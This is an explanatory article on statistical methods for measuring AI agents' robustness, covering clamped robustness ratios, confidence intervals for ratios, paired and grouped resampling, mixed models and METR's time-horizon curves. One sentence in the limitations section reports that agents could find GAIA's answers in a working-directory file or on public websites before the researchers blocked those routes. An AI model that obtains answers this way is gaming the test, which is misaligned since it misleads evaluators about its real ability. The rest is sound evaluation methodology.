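The least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has the same average robustness as one that is right 62.2% of the time. The agent with the highest average robustness is right only 50.3% of the time. The three ratios share a baseline, so averaging them does not remove error in that baseline. If an agent is unlucky on the original tasks, all three ratios are likely to be too high.

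Eight of the 15 agents have a fault ratio of 1.00, including the three least accurate. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that robustness to faults and format changes has largely reached a ceiling. Clamping contributes to the number of perfect scores.

The fault test was also mild. The software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but according to the paper's pseudocode it then made up to three attempts to recover, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reached the agent in only

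0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

or about 2% of calls. An agent that made ten calls had roughly a one-in-five chance of encountering any fault, and it could then try again. A high fault ratio in this test is weak evidence that an agent could cope with a tool that stopped working for an hour. The researchers themselves say that their disturbances cover only a limited part of what agents meet in real use.

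#### Sensitivity to paraphrasing

Paraphrases separated the agents better. On the tracker, no agent has a paraphrase ratio above 0.96, and the lowest is 0.76. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the damage because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in length, subject and number of tasks.

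The paraphrases imitate the way people type, with abbreviations, missing words and spelling mistakes. They sometimes also change the work a task requires. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. Such a paraphrase could raise an agent's score.

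#### Limits of the study

The researchers call their findings tentative. They used two benchmarks with one set of supporting software for each, and other software might produce a different pattern. They acknowledge that normalising by accuracy is only one way to separate reliability from capability and may not work equally well everywhere. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

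While preparing the final version, the researchers discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers, for example in a file in the working directory or on public websites. They blocked the routes they found. Access to the answers matters for robustness as well as accuracy, because an agent that copies an answer has less need to understand a badly worded question.

### How clamping lowers the average

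Clamping removes lucky results above 1 but keeps unlucky ones below it. A model that the disturbance does not affect will therefore have an average score below 1. The following averages assume one run on each of 26 easier and 26 harder tasks, with independent results and the same true success rate on both:

| True success rate on both subsets | Average ratio without clamping | Average ratio with clamping |
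|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

(The averages for the 20% model leave out the 0.3% of cases with no easier successes.)

All three models have a true ratio of 1, but on average the weakest appears the most robust without clamping and the least robust with it. Clamping replaces an upward bias with a downward one. Both biases are largest for weak models, so with clamping, robustness seems to improve with accuracy.

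These illustrative figures overstate the problem in the Princeton study, which ran the same tasks repeatedly in both conditions. Its consistency scores allow an estimate of how much this reduced the problem. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so a lower average score means more variation between runs.

The agent with 62.2% accuracy has a consistency score of 0.69. Suppose both figures apply to τ-bench and the agent ran each of the 26 tasks five times in each condition. If the disturbance had no effect, its clamped ratio would average about 0.98. With only one disturbed run per task, the average would be about 0.96. On GAIA, with 165 tasks and five runs per task in each condition, it would be about 0.99.

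The study's design therefore removes most of the bias for agents of moderate or high accuracy. It removes less for the weakest agent, which has an accuracy of 16.7% and a consistency score of 0.80. On the same assumptions, that agent's ratio on τ-bench would average about 0.93 even if the disturbance had no effect. Differences of a few hundredths between agents' ratios are hard to interpret when the method alone can produce them.

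Limiting scores to a fixed range can also conceal mistakes in a formula. In the preprint, a task's consistency score was one minus the ratio of the variance of its runs to p(1 − p), with negative scores replaced by 0. But the researchers used a version of the variance that, with five runs, is 1.25 times p(1 − p). For every task with mixed results, the formula therefore gave 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, and the software recorded 0, whether the agent had succeeded in one, two, three or four of the five runs.

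Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and Princeton corrected the metric. Four successes out of five now give a consistency score of 0.36. Without the lower limit, the original formula would have given −0.25 for every task with mixed results, and the mistake would have been much easier to notice.

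## Confidence intervals for a ratio and for the gap between two models

Model B's true robustness ratio could be well above or below the observed 0.75, and a confidence interval shows how far. Intervals for ratios take more care than intervals for success rates because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. Comparing two models' ratios involves four uncertain success rates.

### The log-ratio interval

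The standard method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. Random errors in a ratio are lopsided, and taking the logarithm evens them out. If a model solves x_easy of n_easy easier tasks and x_hard of n_hard harder ones, the typical random error in ln R, known as its standard error, is about

SE = √(1/x_hard − 1/n_hard + 1/x_easy − 1/n_easy)

*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (Nath, Saha and Wang, 2022) traces this method to a 1978 paper by Katz and co-workers. The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by e^(1.96 × SE).

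For Model A, the standard error is √(1/9 − 1/20 + 1/18 − 1/20), or 0.258, and the multiplying factor is 1.66. Its ratio of 0.50 therefore has an interval from 0.30 to 0.83. Model B's standard error is 0.438 and its factor is 2.36, so its ratio of 0.75 has an interval from 0.32 to 1.77.

Model A's interval lies entirely below 1, which is good evidence that it does worse on the harder tasks. Model B's interval covers nearly all of Model A's and extends far above 1. B's success rate might be two thirds lower on the harder tasks, or it might be higher.

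The interval's width depends mostly on the number of successes. A model that solves 8 of 200 easier tasks and 6 of 200 harder ones also has a ratio of 0.75, but its interval runs from 0.27 to 2.1. That is wider than Model B's, even though this model attempted ten times as many tasks.

### Testing the gap between Models A and B

Model B's ratio is 1.5 times Model A's. If the four success rates come from independent samples, the squared standard errors of the two log-ratios add up:

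SE of the gap = √(0.258² + 0.438²) = 0.508

The factor is now 2.71, and the interval for the gap runs from 0.55 to 4.1. By this measure, B may be four times as robust as A or little more than half as robust, so twenty tasks per subset are too few to tell which model has the higher ratio.

To find out how many tasks would settle it, suppose the observed success rates are the true ones. An evaluator usually wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude 1. With n tasks per subset, the squared standard error of the gap is 5.17/n, and the required number is

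n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5.17 / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 250

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. If all the samples are independent, that means about 1,000 tasks, because each model needs its own 250 easier and 250 harder ones. With 20 tasks per subset, the power is only about 12%. Nearly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from Model B, which solves fewer tasks.

Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this test. With 150 tasks per subset and the same success rates, Model A's interval would be 0.42 to 0.60 and Model B's 0.55 to 1.03. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap would be 1.04 to 2.16, which excludes 1.

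The required number of tasks also depends on the scale. The 35-point gap between the two models' percentage-point losses has an interval from about −4 to 74 points, and detecting it would take roughly 50 tasks per subset. Detecting the gap on the log-odds scale would also take about 50 per subset. Evaluators should choose the scale before they see the results, as they should with the split between easier and harder tasks.

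Comparing every pair of models on a leaderboard increases the chance of a false positive. The 15 agents on Princeton's reliability tracker make 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally robust, about five pairs would still differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs every pairwise comparison and applies Holm's correction. With 105 pairs, the smallest p-value is compared with 0.05/105, the next smallest with 0.05/104, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

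### How the delta method reaches a ratio

Textbook error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which concerns averages. A success rate is an average of zeros and ones, but a ratio of two success rates is not an average of anything. The delta method closes the gap by treating a curve as a straight line over short distances. Close to a success rate p, a small error d in the rate changes ln p by about d/p. The variance of the success rate is p(1 − p)/n, so the variance of its logarithm is about

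p(1 − p)/n ÷ p² = (1 − p)/(np) = 1/x − 1/n

Adding this quantity for the two subsets and taking the square root gives the log-ratio formula.

With few tasks, the errors are too large for the straight line to approximate the logarithm well. The standard error of Model B's baseline is 11 percentage points. For an error of two standard errors in either direction, the straight line gives a change of 0.55 in the logarithm. If the rate came out two standard errors too low, at 18% instead of 40%, its logarithm would fall by 0.79. If the rate came out two standard errors too high, its logarithm would rise by only 0.44.

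A second problem is that the formula uses the observed success rates in place of the true ones, so a lucky or unlucky sample distorts the interval's width as well as its centre. For example, if a model solves all 20 tasks in each subset, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only the value 1, even though 20 tasks per subset are too few to establish perfect robustness. If the model solves none of the tasks in either subset, the formula requires dividing by zero.

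Applying the delta method to R itself, without logarithms, gives Model B an interval of 0.11 to 1.39, symmetric around 0.75. This version does not account for the lopsided errors, and its lower limit can be negative for weaker models.

### Fieller, Koopman and Bayesian intervals

Fieller's method avoids dividing by an uncertain number. If the true ratio is R, then p_hard − R × p_easy is zero. The method keeps every R for which the observed value of this expression is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which in practice means solving a quadratic equation.

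The method gives no finite interval when the baseline is too low to distinguish from zero. With 20 easier tasks, that happens at three successes or fewer. Four successes on the easier tasks and three on the harder ones give an interval from 0 to 6.5. Nath and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of a Fieller-type method in which, under one combination of settings, the researchers had to discard 16,511 datasets before they had 10,000 with a usable interval. The lack of a finite interval reflects real uncertainty, because the ratio could be almost anything if the denominator could be zero.

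Koopman's score interval also tests every possible R, but it recalculates the standard error each time. For each R, it finds the two success rates that best fit the data while having exactly that ratio, then checks how far the observed counts are from what those rates predict. For Model B and a ratio of 1.72, the best-fitting rates are about 24% on the easier tasks and 42% on the harder ones, which predict 4.9 and 8.4 successes. B's actual counts of 8 and 6 are just compatible with those predictions, so 1.72 is the upper limit.

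This method works even with perfect scores. For a model that solves all 20 tasks in each subset, the Koopman interval is 0.84 to 1.19. If the model solves some harder tasks but no easier ones, the interval still has a lower limit. The method gives no information only when the model solves no tasks in either subset.

The Bayesian route starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, and after x successes in n tasks the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. The calculation is short:

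1. Draw a success rate for the harder subset from its beta distribution.
2. Draw one for the easier subset from its own distribution.
3. Divide the first by the second.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

| Method | Model A | Model B | All 20 solved in both subsets | No easier tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.30 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 1.77 | 1 exactly | No interval |
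| Fieller | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.23 to 1.87 | 1 exactly | No interval |
| Koopman | 0.28 to 0.78 | 0.32 to 1.72 | 0.84 to 1.19 | Lower limit at most |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.32 to 1.72 | 0.87 to 1.15 | Depends heavily on the prior |

For Models A and B, the choice of method matters much less than the shortage of tasks. The same Bayesian draws give an interval for the gap of 0.56 to 3.9 and a probability of about 80% that B's true ratio is higher. Many readers would find that probability more useful than a test result, but it holds only if they accept the prior.

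The Bayesian method always produces an interval, even when the data contain so little information that the interval comes mostly from the prior. For example, if a model fails all 40 tasks, the uniform prior gives an interval from about 0.03 to 37. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, gives one from below 0.002 to above 600.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied document searches in lawsuits, where recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search has found. Estimates of recall depend on a ratio of two rates. When relevant documents were very rare, intervals based on a uniform prior tended to contain the true recall less often than they should, because the prior pulled the low rates upwards.

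Webber also looked at small collections of which assessors had already read a large part. Koopman's 95% intervals covered the true value 97% of the time, because they don't account for the part already read. Intervals based on beta distributions with the Jeffreys prior covered it 92% of the time, and those based on related distributions designed for finite collections covered it 95% of the time. The same problem arises when an evaluator runs a random third of a fixed benchmark to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. Evaluators who treat the tasks as examples of a much larger class of work can use the ordinary methods.

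### Ten methods tested on rare events

The most direct comparison of confidence intervals for a ratio comes from climate science. Researchers run a climate model many times with human greenhouse gas emissions and many times without, count how often an extreme event occurs in each set of runs, and take the ratio of the two rates. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2018) tested ten ways of computing a confidence interval for this ratio.

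They simulated 5,000 datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, event probability and true ratio. The samples had 25, 50, 100 or 400 runs per scenario, the probability of the event with emissions ranged from 1% to 20%, and the true ratio ranged from 1 to 16. The ten methods included the log-ratio interval, Koopman's method and five kinds of bootstrap. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, recalculates the ratio for each one, and uses the spread of those ratios to set the interval.

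Bootstraps fail when counts reach zero. If no event occurred in one scenario, none can occur in any resample of it, so the bootstrap assigns no uncertainty to that zero. Even when 2 of 100 runs contain the event, about 13% of resamples contain none, and their ratios are zero, infinite or undefined. One of the five bootstraps requires the standard deviation of the resampled ratios. Paciorek and colleagues could hardly ever calculate it, so they left that method out of their results. They saw no statistical justification for dropping the resamples that failed.

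For the other methods, they checked the two ends of the interval separately. Each limit should be on the correct side of the true ratio 95% of the time. Their ratio has the larger rate on top, whereas a robustness ratio usually has the smaller one there, so the ends swap places. In terms of a robustness ratio, the results for samples of 100 were:

| Method | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
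| Log-ratio | Cautious | Erratic, sometimes far too high |
| Koopman | Cautious | Slightly too high |
| Wang–Shan | Cautious | Cautious |
| Likelihood ratio | Too low | Slightly too high |
| Bootstraps | Two of four too low | Erratic, sometimes far too high |

The lower limit matters most, because one that is too high understates how fragile a model might be. Wang and Shan's method is the safest for this limit. It calculates exact probabilities for every possible pair of counts and allows for the least favourable underlying success rates, so its intervals are wide and slow to compute. Koopman's method is faster and often gives narrower intervals. The likelihood-ratio method keeps every ratio under which the data are not much less probable than under the best-fitting one. Its intervals are narrower still, partly because they contain the true ratio less often than they should. Paciorek and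 colleagues recommend Koopman or Wang–Shan, and prefer Wang–Shan for small samples if both limits matter.

Their case study shows how the choice of method can change the conclusion. Of 400 simulations of the Texas summer of 2011 with emissions, two were as hot as the real one, compared with none of 400 without emissions. The estimated ratio is infinite, but Koopman's method gives a lower limit of 0.74 and the likelihood-ratio method gives 1.04. Only a researcher using the likelihood-ratio method could report that emissions had made such heat more likely, because its lower limit is above 1. With a milder definition of a hot summer, the counts were 357 and 90, and the two intervals were almost identical, at 3.4 to 4.6 and 3.4 to 4.7.

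No event in these simulations had a true probability above 20%, so the results apply best to models that solve at most a fifth of the easier tasks. They apply less directly to Model B, and still less to Model A. The paper shows coverage only for samples of 100 and 400, but describes coverage at 25 and 50 as similar, though some methods more often gave no limit.

### Small question sets

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar simulation for language-model tests, using success rates, differences and odds ratios. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They repeated the whole process five times.

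With 100 questions, error bars based on the central limit theorem covered the true success rate 92.5% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%. Coverage is worse on smaller tests. Webber calculated that with samples of 20, the size of Model A's and Model B's subsets, the textbook interval covers the true rate 85% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval. High success rates reduce coverage further. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), coverage at high success rates is often under 90% with fewer than 50 items, and occasionally around 60%.

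Bowyer and colleagues recommend different replacements for different jobs:

- For one success rate, use the Wilson interval or a beta distribution.
- For two models tested on different questions, draw both success rates from beta distributions and calculate the difference or odds ratio.
- For two models tested on the same questions, use a Bayesian model that allows their results to be correlated.
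- For questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, use a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group.

They did not test robustness ratios, but their code for comparing two models would handle them if the subtraction were replaced with division. They did test the delta method on the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and, like a ratio, isn't a simple average. They rate both the delta method and the bootstrap as unreliable in small samples.

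The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals because the true success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is exactly what those intervals assume. Their average coverage was therefore guaranteed to be right. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that were mostly good or mostly bad to remove this advantage. The Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally contained the true value at least as often as the textbook intervals.

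There is now an alternative to their Bayesian method for models tested on the same questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. On paired right-or-wrong results, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. The formula gives an interval for a difference in success rates, so it suits evaluators who report percentage points. Neither paper offers a tested method for ratios of paired results.

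### Using the pairs

When the harder tasks are altered versions of the easier ones, the totals leave out useful information. Let b be the number of tasks that the model solves only in the original version and c the number that it solves only in the altered one. The standard error of the log-ratio is then

SE = √((b + c)/(x_easy × x_hard))

Pairing narrows the interval most when few results change. If Model B loses two of its eight original successes and gains none, the interval around its ratio of 0.75 is 0.50 to 1.12, compared with 0.32 to 1.77 unpaired. If it loses four and gains two, the interval is 0.38 to 1.50. Model A loses at least nine of its 18 successes, so even in the best case pairing only narrows its interval from 0.30–0.83 to 0.32–0.79.

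This formula also comes from the delta method and has the same weaknesses in small samples. An evaluator can instead compute a Bayesian interval by adapting the approach that Bowyer and colleagues use for the F1 score. Each task falls into one of four groups: solved in both versions, only in the original, only in the altered version, or in neither. The evaluator adds one to the count in each group, uses the four totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a beta distribution extended to more than two outcomes), draws sets of four probabilities from it, and calculates the ratio from each set. In the example where Model B loses two successes and gains none, the interval runs from just under 0.5 to about 1.2.

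### Resampling whole tasks

Comparing two models in a paired design produces at least four results per task, and all four depend partly on the difficulty of that task. Formulas for this exist, but resampling is easier to adapt to a complicated design:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each task drawn, take all its results together: both models, both versions and every run.
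3. Calculate each model's ratio and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

If the easier and harder subsets contain different tasks, the evaluator resamples tasks within each subset separately, so that the subset sizes stay fixed, and keeps both models' results on each task together. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how language models reason with limited computation, for example, resamples questions within each combination of subject and difficulty and uses the same questions for every method it compares.

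The gain from keeping results together can be large. Suppose 20 tasks have a strict order of difficulty. Model A solves the first 18 in their original form and the first 9 in their altered form, and Model B solves the first 8 and the first 6. Each task then contributes

z = B_hard/0.30 − B_easy/0.40 − A_hard/0.45 + A_easy/0.90

to the error in the logarithm of the gap, where B_hard is 1 if Model B solved the altered version and 0 if it did not, and likewise for the others. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, divided by the number of tasks. It comes to 0.312, and the interval for the gap narrows from 0.55–4.1 to 0.81–2.8. About 93 tasks would give 80% power, with both models attempting both versions of each. Independent samples would require about 1,000. Real tasks don't line up so neatly, and the saving will usually be smaller. *Attention-Path Fragility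 as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of predicting a model's mistakes, reports that pairing roughly halved the width of its intervals on CoQA, a set of conversational questions.

Resampling the wrong unit can make a confidence interval miss the true score far more often than it should. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which agents operate 15 simulated phone apps. It has 387 task templates, such as sending a sum of money to a named person, and each can appear with different data, colours and starting screens. The researchers simulated results with a known true score. When they resampled only the repeated runs, their 95% intervals covered the true score 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when they also resampled the data and screen settings, and to 95% when they resampled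 the task templates as well.

The same mistake is easy to make with altered tasks. Counting five paraphrases of one instruction as five separate tasks makes the interval too narrow, because they are all versions of one task. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) handles the equivalent problem, questions translated into several languages, by keeping all translations of a question together in every resample.

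### Tasks that come in groups

Sometimes a whole task is still too small a unit. Bugs from the same code repository resemble one another, and a model that struggles with one is likely to struggle with the rest. If a group has m tasks and the correlation between results within it is ρ, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each of Model B's subsets has 20 tasks, five from each of four repositories, and results on tasks from the same repository have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, so the 20 tasks give about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the log-ratio interval for Model B widens from 0.32–1.77 to 0.24–2.4.

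When groups are large, correlation within them can make the interval much wider. Nath and colleagues reanalysed trials in which 60% of patients on a low dose of certain antidepressants had side effects, compared with 39% on a placebo. Treating the 1,258 patients as independent gives an interval for the ratio of about 1.37 to 1.74. But the patients came from 16 studies, and results within a study were correlated at about 0.17. After adjusting the sample sizes for this, Nath and colleagues used the same log-ratio method and got an interval of 1.09 to 2.20, which is three times as wide.

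In other cases the intervals widen only modestly. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares models' research proposals in pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 sets of background papers. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals for four models by 11% to 27%, and the order of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model reproduces the standard paired and grouped calculations and extends them to any number of AI models. A mixed model estimates the AI models' performance and the variation between questions or groups together.

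Resampling groups works poorly when there are few of them. *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of how to steer language models, had only three groups per comparison and did not treat the resulting ranges as formal 95% intervals. Three groups can be drawn in only ten combinations, so the resampled results take very few values. An evaluator whose tasks come from three repositories can describe how the model did on those three, but has little basis for an interval about repositories in general. The intervals in D'Oro and colleagues are similarly limited to the 15 apps they tested, because they never resample the apps.

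A bootstrap needs a fairly large number of tasks, even when they are independent. In Arawjo's simulations, almost every kind of bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow below 100 items, and on paired right-or-wrong results none reached its nominal coverage even at 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Models A and B have only 20 tasks per subset, so their resampled intervals should be treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. The bootstrap should use unclamped ratios, because clamping cuts off the upper end of the interval.

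## Modelling success across the whole range of difficulty

Splitting tasks into easier and harder subsets discards most of what the evaluator knows about their difficulty. If the boundary is one hour of human work, a task that takes 61 minutes counts the same as one that takes ten hours. An evaluator can instead give every task a difficulty score and fit a curve that predicts the chance of success at each difficulty. The curve's position shows how capable a model is, and its steepness shows how quickly performance falls as tasks get harder.

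### Logistic regression with an interaction

The usual curve comes from logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success from a sum of terms. To compare Models A and B, let M be 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B, and let D be the difficulty level, counting up from 0. Then

log-odds(p) = β₀ + β₁M + β₂D + β₃(M × D)

- β₀ is Model A's log-odds of success on the easiest tasks.
- β₁ is the difference between the two models on those tasks.
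- β₂ is the change in Model A's log-odds with each step up in difficulty.
- β₃, the interaction, is how much Model B's change per step differs from Model A's.

If β₃ is zero, both models lose the same log-odds per step and differ only in capability. If it is positive, Model B loses less than Model A.

With two difficulty levels, the four coefficients reproduce the four success rates exactly, so the equation adds nothing to the comparison of log-odds. The equation becomes more useful with a third level. Suppose both models also attempt 20 tasks of medium difficulty, and A solves 14 while B solves 7.

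| Difficulty | Model A, observed | Model A, fitted | Model B, observed | Model B, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 0) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 89% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40% |
| Medium (D = 1) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 72% | 7 of 20 (35%) | 35% |
| Hard (D = 2) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 44% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 30% |

The fitted coefficients are β₀ = 2.10, β₁ = −2.51, β₂ = −1.17 and β₃ = 0.95. Model A's log-odds of success fall by 1.17 per step of difficulty, and Model B's fall by 0.22.

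The 95% interval for the interaction runs from −0.08 to 1.98, so the data are barely compatible with equal losses. The medium tasks added little precision. Without them, the interaction over the whole range is 1.96, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.1, which is just as inconclusive. Tasks in the middle of the range provide little information about a line's slope, though they can be used to test whether it is straight. An evaluator who wants a precise slope needs more tasks at the two ends.

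Unlike a ratio, the regression also predicts success on tasks that nobody has run. One step beyond the hard level, it gives Model A a 20% chance of success and Model B a 26% chance, so the weaker model would overtake the stronger one. That prediction depends entirely on the estimated difference in slopes. The true difference could be zero, in which case A would stay ahead at every difficulty.

The equation also works for a paired design, where D is 0 for the original version of a task and 1 for the altered version. The coefficient β₃ then shows whether the alteration lowers one model's log-odds of success more than the other's.

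### Differences between individual tasks

So far the regression treats all tasks at one level as equally hard and all runs as independent, but real results look quite different. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that 83% of the model–task pairs had the same result on every run, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

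A mixed model deals with this by adding a term for each task:

log-odds(p) = β₀ + β₁M + β₂D + β₃(M × D) + u_task

A positive u means that a task is easier than others at its level. The model assumes that these effects, called random effects, follow a bell curve around zero, and it estimates how widely they vary. Because Models A and B share the same u on the same task, an unusually hard batch of tasks distorts the comparison between them less. With u included, the slopes describe losses on individual tasks rather than in the overall success rate.

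One effect per task may not be enough, since a particular model can be good at a task that most models fail. A beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each combination of model and task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the predicted rate. Ten identical results from one model on one task then provide much less evidence than ten independent results.

Item response models estimate every task's difficulty from the results themselves, so the evaluator needs results from many AI models but no difficulty labels or human times. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, every AI model loses the same amount of log-odds for a given increase in difficulty, so an evaluator who wants to compare robustness has to add a separate slope for each AI model.

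*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to these methods from NIST, the US standards agency. It fits mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions.

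NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the guide, describes the estimated difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chemistry questions were the hardest for the models. The question writers' own labels, which ran from hard undergraduate level to expert level, were only weakly related to the estimates, and the typical question was about equally hard under each label. A ratio comparing performance on "expert" and "undergraduate" questions would therefore probably be near 1 whether or not the model was robust.

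In the second finding, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task asks about tables of penguins, and the other asks whether an argument is valid. The models' results on the penguin task were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate for the logic task more than the one for the penguin task, while extra questions would improve the penguin estimate more.

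### Partial pooling and small subsets

Evaluators often want to know how much performance a model loses in each of several subjects, some of which have few tasks. Estimating each subject separately gives very noisy estimates for the small ones, while combining them all hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each subject's estimate towards the average, with the largest adjustments for subjects with the weakest data.

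In the simplest case, the pooled estimate is a weighted average:

pooled loss = w × measured loss + (1 − w) × average loss

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true losses across subjects and SE is the standard error of the measured loss. Suppose a model loses 1 unit of log-odds in the average subject and τ is 0.5. In biology it solves 12 of 20 easier tasks and 3 of 20 harder ones. In coding its success rates are the same, but it attempted ten times as many tasks.

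| | Easier | Harder | Measured loss | w | Pooled loss | Plain ratio | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2.14 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Coding | 120 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 2.14 | 0.81 | 1.92 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

(The pooled ratios keep the baseline at 60%.)

The biology result moves most of the way to the average because chance could easily have produced it on 20 tasks. Pooling also reduces the typical error in the biology estimate from 0.77 to 0.42 units. In practice the evaluator has to estimate τ and the average loss too, so the gain is somewhat smaller.

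If biology really is a weak spot, pooling makes the weakness look less serious than it is, which matters if the evaluator's job is to find dangerous failures. The method also assumes there is no reason in advance to expect biology to differ from the other subjects.

The UK AI Security Institute has released software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with three examples that use Bayesian models with several levels, such as questions within subjects. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with 47% accuracy and 6,768 reasoning questions with 84%. A plain average over all answers gives about 78%, because most questions tested reasoning. The Bayesian model estimates overall performance as halfway between the two domains.

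The third example is the closest to a study of robustness. Four language models attempted the 165 GAIA tasks, which span three difficulty levels, up to ten times per task, and two of the models did so with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones. A single average for each model would have hidden this difference. Most tasks had success rates close to 0 or 100%, and a beta-binomial model fitted the results better than a model that didn't allow each task its own success rate.

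However, the equation for this example uses one difficulty effect for all four models. It lets the benefit of reasoning vary with difficulty, but otherwise assumes that every model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount on harder tasks. To compare the models' robustness, an evaluator would have to add an interaction between model and difficulty.

*HiBayES* claims to give stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but each of its examples contains about 8,000 to 16,000 answers. With so much data, the prior has little influence. The prior in the first example assumes that domains typically differ by about 0.1 units of log-odds, but the measured gap between coding and reasoning was 1.8. If each domain had only 20 questions and kept its measured success rate, that prior would make the two estimates almost equal. A small evaluation needs a prior that the evaluator can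 defend, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model.

One of their rules is unsafe for small samples. If one model's interval lies inside another's, they conclude that the two models perform equally well. But a model that solves 5 of 10 tasks has an interval from about 24% to 76%, which contains the interval for a model that solves 350 of 500. The first model might be as good as the second, or far worse.

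### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind is METR's. It uses the time a task takes people as the measure of difficulty, and each AI model gets its own curve:

log-odds(p) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is its slope. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80%, so the model reaches 80% at a task length of

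h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The distance between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the log-odds of success fell by 0.5 to 0.7 with each doubling of task length.

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of one hour, but one loses 0.6 units per doubling and the other loses 1.2.

| Human time | Success rate, 0.6 per doubling | Success rate, 1.2 per doubling |
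|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 8% |

With four-hour tasks as the harder subset and 15-minute tasks as the easier one, the model with the steeper curve has a ratio of 0.09, and the other model has a ratio of 0.30. The lower ratio makes the first model look fragile, but it is the better choice for any task shorter than an hour. Its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for the other model.

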